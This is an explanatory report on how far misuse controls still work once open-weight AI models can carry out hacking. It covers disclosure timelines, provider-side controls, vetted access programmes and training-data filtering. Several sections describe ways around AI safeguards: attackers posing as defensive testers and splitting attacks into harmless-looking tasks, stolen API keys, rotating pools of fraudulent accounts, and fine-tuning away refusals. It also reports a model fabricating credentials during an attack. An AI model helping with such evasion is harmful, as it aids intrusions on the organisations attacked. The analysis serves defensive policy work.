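# Controlling access to dangerous security knowledge once open-weight AI models can use it

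## What are open-weight models, and how does security knowledge become public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through services its developer controls. The difference matters for computer security because a model that helps a programmer repair a flaw can also help an intruder exploit it. The developer of a closed model can act against misuse with identity checks, monitoring, request filters, usage limits and account bans. These provider-side controls work only while a provider runs the model, so they don't affect a person who runs a downloaded copy in private.

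Much of the knowledge about software flaws is also public, and deliberately so. Software makers publish fixes, advisories describe what the fixes repair, and a shared catalogue lists the flaws, because the people who run the software could not protect themselves otherwise. Attackers read the same information. Turning it into an attack used to take scarce expertise, but AI models now supply a growing part of that expertise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking tasks. So what can anyone still control when both the information and a model able to use it are public?

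### What a developer gives away with the weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different parts of its input, and so as the record of what it has learned. The model Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them at any one step (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). At one byte per weight, they would all fit on an ordinary hard drive, so copying the model is easy. Running it is harder, because the computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory.

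People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. Rebuilding an AI model requires its training data and training code, which most developers of "open" models keep private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it. The weights matter most for misuse because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change what it does. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited this.

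Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, itself publishes open-weight models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have offered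 a better version but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

### Four places where a model can run

A closed model runs only on services its developer controls. An open-weight model can run in any of four places, and where it runs determines who can monitor the user and who can cut off their access.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
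| The developer's own service | The developer, including requests and answers | The developer |
| Another inference provider | That provider, including requests and answers | That provider |
| Rented cloud machines | The cloud company, which knows the customer and the amount of computing but not normally the requests | The cloud company, by closing the account or shutting down the machines |
| The user's own hardware | Nobody outside | Nobody, short of reaching the machine itself |

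A developer that runs a model on its own service has the full set of controls listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026): monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse, and withdrawing the model altogether. Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse, whether trained into the model or placed around it. Developers of open-weight models often run such a service too, but a ban there does little to stop a determined user because the same model is available elsewhere.

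People can also use an open-weight model through an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Ansari (2026) stresses in *Beyond Training* that the developer who trains a model, the company that serves it and the person who sends the requests are often separate parties, so rules addressed to the developer may miss the party that could act. An inference provider can monitor use and ban users just as a developer can, if it chooses to, but outsiders have trouble checking what it does. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent, had to build a statistical test, described in *Ventor-QTest*, to judge how faithfully such companies serve the models they advertise. The test sends the same request many times and studies the spread of the answers.

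A user can also rent machines from a cloud company and load the weights onto them. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies already collect technical data for billing and managing equipment, and could probably use it to tell whether a customer is training or running a model. They can refuse a customer, reduce the computing power on offer or stop a job. But the data covers how much computing power each customer used and for what broad type of work, so a company may know that a customer has run a large model continuously for a week without knowing whether it was translating novels or probing a bank's systems for weaknesses. The paper's proposals also focus on very large users of computing power, so a customer who runs a single downloaded model may go unnoticed.

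Outside oversight ends once a model runs on the user's own hardware. Private hosting also provides many of the benefits of open weights. AISI notes that it sends no data back to the developer, costs only the computing, and gives users a model that no company can change or retire. The remaining obstacles are practical. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced groups. Smaller models run on consumer machines. In both cases, the user needs more than the weights. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) lists public registries, descriptive data, standard file formats, conversion scripts and the software that runs the model. It finds that one company, Hugging Face, whose website hosts most well-known open models, is nearly unavoidable. Such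 a host can take a model down, but as AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* pointed out in 2025, this slows the model's spread without removing existing copies.

### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of one. Most researchers who find a vulnerability and want it fixed follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the vendor privately and publish the details later, usually at a set deadline. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that mediates between finders and vendors, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

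Larkspur is an imaginary open-source component that reads calendar files. Several companies build it into the scheduling software they sell to hospitals. On 3 March a researcher discovers a flaw in it. She may be the only person who knows, but she cannot count on that, because CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that other people can find the same flaw. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that its vendor does not yet know about or has not fixed.

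On 5 March she reports it privately to the volunteers who maintain Larkspur and sets a disclosure window, the number of days between the private report and publication. She chooses 90 days, so the details will come out on 3 June. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, also currently uses 90 days, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*. The maintainers check the report, rank it against their other work and start on a fix. Hospitals and the companies that supply them don't yet know about the flaw. Telling those companies early would let them prepare, but CERT/CC cautions that every added party and every added week makes a leak more likely. The flaw remains a zero-day throughout, because a vendor's knowledge of a flaw protects nobody until there is a fix.

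Meanwhile, the researcher asks for a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each known flaw a single public name. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Red Hat assign numbers for their own products, as CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* explains. When a vendor does not assign its own numbers, the nonprofit MITRE sometimes gives one to the discoverer, who passes it to the vendor before anything is public. The entry for Larkspur is at first only "reserved", which means that the number exists but the details do not yet appear, according to Radical Notion's *The CVE Lifecycle*.

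On 20 April the maintainers put the corrected code in Larkspur's public repository without announcing it. Anyone can now compare the old code with the new, so someone could work out the flaw before any hospital has heard of it. The flaw is now an n-day, a vulnerability that is already public or fixed but still present on some machines. This also begins the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users having it installed. Keeping the source code secret would not have prevented this, because an update contains the repaired program and attackers can compare that with the old one. Silvanovich thinks AI models do this work so quickly that defenders should expect almost no delay between a patch and its exploitation.

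A week later, on 27 April, the maintainers release a new version with an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the fix. The CVE entry changes from "reserved" to "published" and gains a short description and some references. It contains no instructions for an attack. CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerabilities & Exposures (CVE)* calls the catalogue a naming layer, which scanners and vendors rely on to be sure they mean the same flaw. In principle, everyone can now find out that Larkspur needs an update.

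The hospitals are no safer yet, because they run a scheduling product that contains the old Larkspur and must wait for the company that sells it to ship an update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, named this delay between suppliers the "upstream patch gap". The scheduling company ships its update on 8 June, five days after the researcher's window runs out and her full account appears. One hospital installs the update on 20 June, two months after the fix became public. A small clinic without technical staff never installs it, so its patch gap never ends, and attackers can still use every description of the flaw that helped others close it.

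### Facts, methods and skill

"Dangerous security knowledge" can mean a fact about one flaw, a general method, or the skill to turn either into an attack. Attempts at control affect each of these very differently.

The fact that a certain version of Larkspur mishandles certain files is useful only against that version. A handful of people can keep it secret for some weeks, and it loses its value to attackers as hospitals install the update. A method, such as a way of searching code for a common type of mistake, applies to thousands of programs and remains useful after each individual fix. Textbooks, courses and conference talks teach such methods, and nobody can withdraw them now. Skill is an experienced person's ability to choose the method that suits the target, notice why an attempt has failed and try something else. It could not be written down, so when only people had it, anyone who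 wanted more of it had to train or hire them. An open-weight model puts some of that skill in a file that anyone can copy.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested both what the model knew about dangerous fields, including offensive hacking, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. A model could answer questions about hacking well but be bad at carrying out an attack, and a hospital with an unpatched scheduling system should worry about whether it can carry one out.

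Defenders need all of this knowledge, including the dangerous part. An administrator has to know the fact to decide which machines to update first. Larkspur's maintainers need the method, because a programmer who made a mistake in one place may have made it in others. They also need some of the attacker's skill to confirm that a reported flaw is real or to check that a fix works. According to Casper and colleagues, hacking and defence are so closely intertwined that researchers do not yet know whether a developer can remove the harmful ability from a model's training and keep the other.

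In July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, the company's responders wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading models on commercial services, whose filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. They then completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cautions that the episode is not evidence that ordinary access to hosted models caused the attack or that published weights would have prevented it, because OpenAI connected the break-in with its own internal security tests, in which models ran with reduced safeguards.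 Hugging Face recommended keeping the filters on hosted services and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that those services block.

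## Which controls still work when a model is downloaded?

A company that sells access to an AI model has eight main controls against misuse: identity checks, trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring across sessions, usage limits, account bans, vetted access, and withdrawal of the model. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy, and someone who holds the weights can remove those refusals. The better the other seven controls work on closed services, the more their loss matters. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how well they work.

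### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented success of these controls. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. It also made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. They still got into a handful of the targets.

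Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators claimed to be employees of security companies doing defensive testing, and their software split the attack into tasks for Claude that each looked like ordinary technical work. Anthropic eventually caught them because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days, it mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities.

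If the group had used a downloaded model, no company would have had records to search or accounts to close. But the bans could not undo what the group had already achieved, and Anthropic found evidence that the operators had handed their access to victims' networks to other teams. Anthropic also could not know whether the operators continued with another developer's models, because it sees only the use of its own.

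### Identity checks, refusals and filters

An identity check ties an account to a real person or organisation. It keeps out people who will not give a name, and it gives investigators a lead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes systems that can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Users who fail the check lose their accounts.

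However, the person using an account may not be its owner. In spring 2026 a lone hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. Throughout the month-long campaign, the attacker used only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The traffic on Anthropic's systems appeared to come from the customers who owned the keys.

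Developers train models to decline certain requests. These refusals are part of the model itself and depend only on the conversation. A filter is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and can block them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) allows a comparison of the two by reporting how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced hacking requests in the company's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent with every safeguard in place and 2.0 percent with the looser filters that vetted users get. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training the same model further, partly to make it refuse less, completed 95.0 percent.

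For these requests, the trained refusals alone were enough to do nearly all the blocking, and further training removed them. Filters may matter more for milder requests, which the test did not include. OpenAI did this further training on its own model, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and AISI says refusals in such models are often easy to reverse. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model refused a few tasks, but this hardly hindered the testers.

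In June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of one model with different filters. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity filters lifted, is for a small group of defenders and companies that run important infrastructure. When Fable's filters detect a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user so. Similar filters cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. More than 95 percent of sessions trigger none of these filters, though Anthropic admits that they also catch harmless requests.

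People testing the filters for weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around them, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot rule such methods out, and wants them to be slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them. Fable and Mythos differ only in the software around the weights, so publishing the weights of Fable 5 would in effect give everyone Mythos 5.

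Filters also have trouble judging intent. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies after telling the models he had permission. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security testing from crime without knowing what the user intends. The case is weak evidence about filters as strict as Fable's, because Anthropic had not put blocking filters for cybersecurity even on the later Opus 4.6. But strict filters obstruct honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates, as Hugging Face's responders did after the break-in at their company.

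### Monitoring, usage limits and bans

Monitoring across sessions means tracking what an account or set of linked accounts does over days and weeks. It caught the espionage group after Claude's refusals had failed. It requires the provider to keep records. Anthropic announced at the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it would keep all traffic on models of that strength for 30 days, even when customers reached them through another company. It wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and new ways to get around its filters. This retention is a drawback for customers with confidential work. Anthropic promised them that it would log every time a person looked at the data and delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

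A usage limit caps how much one account can do. This slows an automated attack, and the provider only has to count requests. But an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. Anthropic found in 2026 that the Chinese company Alibaba was using Claude's answers to train its own models. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 860 per account. A cap low enough to stop it would probably have hampered programmers who leave coding agents running all day.

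Bans have the same weakness. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but a banned user can open another account. When Anthropic banned a pool of almost 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Misuse is harder to stop when the key is stolen, because the provider first has to notice that someone else is using a legitimate customer's key. One group of extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks.

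### Vetted access

Strict filters for everyone would leave defenders worse off, so both companies now loosen them for users they have verified. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use them.

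OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Applicants describe their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and OpenAI checks their identity and weighs the risks. Daybreak Blue, which is open to individuals, relaxes refusals on some general-purpose models for work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds the models OpenAI has trained specially for security. According to OpenAI, one of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and a verified security set-up. OpenAI has also become stricter as its general models have improved. Blue relaxes refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra face the same safeguards as the public.

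Approved users still face controls. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards would still stop vetted users from stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and an administrator must turn on access for particular staff or projects. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that are much harder to steal over the internet than a password.

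Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission.) The programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models until Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that it would also cover Mythos. The volunteers who maintain Larkspur, the imaginary calendar component, could apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. It considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

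Both programmes depend on the developer knowing who is using its models. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to pass their access on to customers, and Axios reports that it makes separate arrangements with companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco, which build its models into security products. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review the automatic warnings its systems raise. Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, does not yet support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers cannot join Anthropic's programme. The exceptions are organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from data retention, where it has to rely on trust in the customer because it lacks the records. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI said it might limit its more permissive models where it could not see who was using them or why.

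Vetted users become targets for attackers. Anthropic has seen attackers try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside testers and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Vetting also stops being effective once an open-weight model can do the same work, because an applicant whom OpenAI turns down can download that model.

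### Withdrawing a model

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from everyone at once. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them, and later restored it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release the two models because of worries about safety and national security. At the same time, programmers were enthusiastically trying out an open-weight model that nobody could suspend, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

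Withdrawing a model affects good and bad users alike. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thought the suspension made no sense. He argued that it took the strongest model, whose use staff monitored around the clock for misuse, away from defenders just as attackers gained a nearly comparable model that they could run unseen. A developer can also retire a permissive model on a schedule, as OpenAI plans to do with the API for GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027.

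### The controls in four places

For an open-weight model, the fate of each control depends on which of the four places the model runs in.

| Control | Developer's own service | Another inference provider | Rented cloud machines | User's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Yes | If the provider makes them | Yes, on whoever rents the machines | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless someone has altered the model | Until the user alters the model | Until the user alters the model |
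| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | If the provider installs them | No | No |
| Monitoring across sessions | Yes | If the provider keeps records | Only of how much computing the customer uses | No |
| Usage limits | Yes | If the provider sets them | On machines, but not on requests | No |
| Account bans | From this service only | From that provider only | From that cloud company only | No |
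| Vetted access | Yes, but anyone can download the same model | If the provider wants it, with the same drawback | No | No |
| Withdrawal of the model | From this service only | From that provider only | Only by shutting down the machines | No |

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, reached the same conclusion about rate limits, access controls and monitoring once users can run a model independently. He added that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model because no provider has a record of its use.

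### Where a banned user can go

Suppose a provider bans a man who has been using its closed model to break into dental practices and steal patient records. He may first try to get back to the same model through a reseller. Resellers offer cheap access, but their customers are easy to defraud. Anthropic describes a group that advertised discounted Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' logins. Lawful sellers may not know about the ban, so the thief could regain access through them. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, chasepd describes being mistakenly banned from Claude while working in security, then finding it still available through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models.

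An attacker who moves to a rival closed service faces similar controls, but the new provider has no record of his earlier activity unless the first provider has passed on a warning. Anthropic shares what it learns about attackers with other companies when it thinks this is appropriate.

An attacker can also use an open-weight model through its developer's own hosted service. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, investigated an attacker who ran a largely automated campaign on DeepSeek. The attacker had also set up several other Chinese models and made limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Forkast, the attacker used DeepSeek's hosted service after safety controls on the Western models blocked the attempts. Unit 42 is more cautious about the motive, describing the limited use of the Western tools as consistent with comparing products.

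If the developer of the open-weight model also banned the thief, the thief could buy access to the same model from an independent inference provider, and switch to a second provider if the first one banned him. He could then rent machines and load the weights himself, in which case only the cloud company would have an account to close. He could also run the model on his own hardware, which would not require an account with anyone.

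Saxe thinks the loss of the provider's logs changes the most for attackers. On a hosted service, attackers who got past the refusals and kept their accounts still left logs that could later expose their methods, goals and targets, and Saxe believes this risk deterred many of them. The argument is plausible, but Saxe gives no figures for it, and the trade in stolen API keys suggests that many attackers accepted the risk.

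### What the companies in between can do

Inference providers, cloud companies and model-hosting sites can all screen their users. Competition limits how well this works for inference providers, because a person turned away by one can buy the same model from another. A determined user therefore faces only the controls of the laxest provider. By contrast, a person whom Anthropic turns away has to settle for a different model.

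Cloud companies can help control access to a model if they have a reason to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, and customers who want vetted access through them must link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal. On one of Google's services, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic can set these terms because the cloud companies need its permission to offer the model. When a customer rents only the machines and runs an open-weight model on them, no developer can set such terms.

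A hosting site could ask for a name before each download. This would miss anyone who got the file from somebody else, but it might deter casually curious people and give investigators a list of early downloaders.

### The cost of running a model privately

Saxe writes that GLM-5.2 can run on eight H200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Each has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 32 on a high-end gaming card. Eight H200s hold about 1,130 gigabytes, which would just fit Inkling's weights at one byte each and leave some 150 gigabytes for computation. A company or an intelligence service can afford a machine with eight H200s. A lone criminal would more likely rent one through a cloud account, which the provider could close.

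For occasional use, hosted access is much cheaper than buying hardware, so the main reason to buy hardware is secrecy. AISI estimated the cost of letting a model spend 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) on attacking a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, one run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

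The hardware requirement is also likely to fall. Saxe expects compressed versions of GLM-5.2 that run on less hardware. Uren believes the hacker with 14 victims could have automated his attacks just as well with something like Qwen 3.6 on a local machine, although Uren reports no test of this.

The skill required is harder to measure. Someone has to install the software that runs the model, keep it working and connect it to other tools. A commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals had not used DeepSeek's models more, and guessed that large models are still difficult to deploy and that outside providers may be monitoring use. Criminals already sell one another malware and stolen passwords, and Saxe expects a black market in access to privately run models too, so that only the seller needs the machine and the expertise. Buyers would have to trust a criminal with a record of everything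 they did, and the fake Claude reseller's customers fared badly after doing so.

### Do misusers choose convenience?

A common reply is that controls on hosted services still prevent a lot of harm because most misusers take the easiest route. Some evidence supports this. The hacker in Uren's account and the people behind the 832 banned accounts used closed models, although they could have downloaded open ones for free. If Forkast is right, the attacker Unit 42 studied used a hosted service even for an open-weight model.

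These cases are a biased sample, however, because they come from providers' own records or from attackers careless enough to leave their files behind. Someone who runs a model privately appears in no provider's records, and nobody can say what share of misusers does this. Misusers may also choose closed models because they are more capable, not just more convenient. Saxe describes GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as the first open-weight model widely considered able to carry out long tasks by itself. The espionage group of 2025 had plenty of resources and may have put up with Anthropic's monitoring because no open model could do the job, a reason that weakens as open models improve.

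It is also uncertain how much misuse the controls prevent and how much they only move elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers tried to extract Fable 5's hacking abilities to train their own model, gave up because of its filters, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. The filters protected the strongest model, but the researchers continued with other models. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026, though Fable had been publicly available only since June.

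Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and wants governments to concentrate on defences. He is probably right about attackers with money, patience and a reason to hide, but many attackers are not like that. The hacker he describes edited his CV on the same compromised server he used to launch his attacks, which gave investigators his full name and education history. He was unlikely to set up a machine with eight H200s, but he could easily have opened an account with an inference provider. Stopping people like him depends largely on how carefully these providers check their customers.

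## Can a developer make open weights safer before releasing them?

Once someone runs a model on their own machine, the only safeguards left are those inside the weights, and the developer has to put them there before publication. Developers can take four main measures at that stage, two of which change the model. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data, and modification-resistant training is meant to make the finished model hard to retrain for harmful work. The other two measures help the developer decide whether and when to publish. In worst-case testing, the developer's staff retrain the model to be as dangerous as they can make it and then measure what it can do. In a staged release, a few outsiders get access before the weights are published.

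In 2025, researchers on AISI's safeguards team rated training-data filtering among the most important of these measures, along with audits by people who have full access to the model and can test altered versions as well as the original. They also saw some use in measures that are easy to defeat, such as a content filter published along with the weights. Anyone can switch the filter off, but a company that builds a homework helper on the model will probably leave it on.

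### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A large model first goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Many developers add mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In post-training, developers turn the model into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and the training strengthens whatever led to success. They also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage. By then it already has the knowledge it is learning to withhold, so a little retraining can bring that knowledge back out.

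Modification-resistant training is meant to prevent this. The developer simulates the retraining an attacker might do and adjusts the weights so that such retraining has little effect. Results so far are poor. AISI wrote in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the existing methods. The attacker has the easier job because they need only one kind of retraining that works and can keep trying in private for years, while the developer must anticipate every kind.

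A developer can filter its training data to try to keep the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. The best evidence that this can work comes from biology, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, removing text relevant to biological threats from the training data for some of them. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Filtering was more than ten times as effective against this as defences added after training, and the filtered models lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. An attacker could still teach such a model the missing subject, but would have to collect the material and pay for extensive training.

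Filtering is hard to do accurately. The web is too large for people to read, so developers rely on software that lets some dangerous text through and mistakenly throws out harmless text the model would have learned from. AISI noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all reported looking into filtering, but that outsiders knew little about their methods or how well they worked.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

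In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it had tried to limit the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made the model by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general mid-training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It announced this a week after China had proposed export controls on AI tools for producing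 malware and finding vulnerabilities, so it may also have had its own government in mind.

Moonshot then used its own unpublished test to compare the filtered model with a version that had kept the security material. The tasks involve recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its protections switched on. For each task, the model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of K3 and of a rival open model from DeepSeek.

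| Model | Tasks solved | The same score on a test of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 19 |

Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. The unfiltered build had gained 57.2 points over K3, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Even that small effect is uncertain, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, though 42 or 63 would also fit. If there were 21, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

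Moonshot attributes the small effect to general skill in coding and debugging, which carries over to security work. Suppose a volunteer who maintains Larkspur, the imaginary calendar component, asks a model why a certain file makes the program crash. To answer, the model has to trace the file through the code to the line where the programmer assumed something that isn't always true. An attacker looking for a way in would begin with the same question. Moonshot could remove texts and exercises that were recognisably about security, but it could not remove the ability to find mistakes in code without spoiling the product. K3.1 Pro clearly remained good at coding, scoring 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.4.

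The timing of the filter probably mattered too. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began. To do the same, Moonshot would have had to retrain a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, about 400 times as many weights as theirs had. Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on hacking at that size, so filtering from the start might work better. Even then, the coding skill that carries over to hacking would probably limit the gain.

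K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test without the filter, but it scored just below that model with the filter, so it gave attackers little that DeepSeek had not already made available. But under a rule about rank, each developer can point to the others' models to justify a release, so the ability available to everyone can keep rising without anyone breaking the rule. Maier reports that Moonshot also justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But a closed model can be public without its hacking ability being public. Anthropic's filters keep most users from using Fable 5 for security work, and according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's downloadable model roughly matches the version that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

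### A filtered model can still read

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it in a prompt or a search tool retrieved it. This is an important limit, but it may be tolerable in biology, because some of the most dangerous details are hard to find and a person who has them still needs materials, a laboratory and practical experience.

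Security information is much easier to supply to a model. Larkspur's maintainers had to publish both their corrected code and their advisory. A model that finished training before then contains no information about the flaw, whether or not its developer filtered the data, but anyone who wants its help can give it the advisory and the two versions of the code. The same is true of every vulnerability made public after a model's training ends, because the training data contains nothing about it for a filter to remove.

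Filtering can do more to limit knowledge of methods, but an attacker can give the model a textbook or let it search for one. Skill is the hardest to filter because so much of it comes from ordinary programming. Moonshot's test reflects these limits fairly well. The model had the source code and a hint, as a real attacker's model would, and missing background knowledge made little difference under those conditions.

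AISI also lists teaching a model false information about a harmful subject as an idea for researchers to explore. This too looks less promising for security than for biology. Checking false information about a virus takes a laboratory, but a model that has a copy of the target software can run an attack, detect the failure and try something else, so the false information would not mislead it for long.

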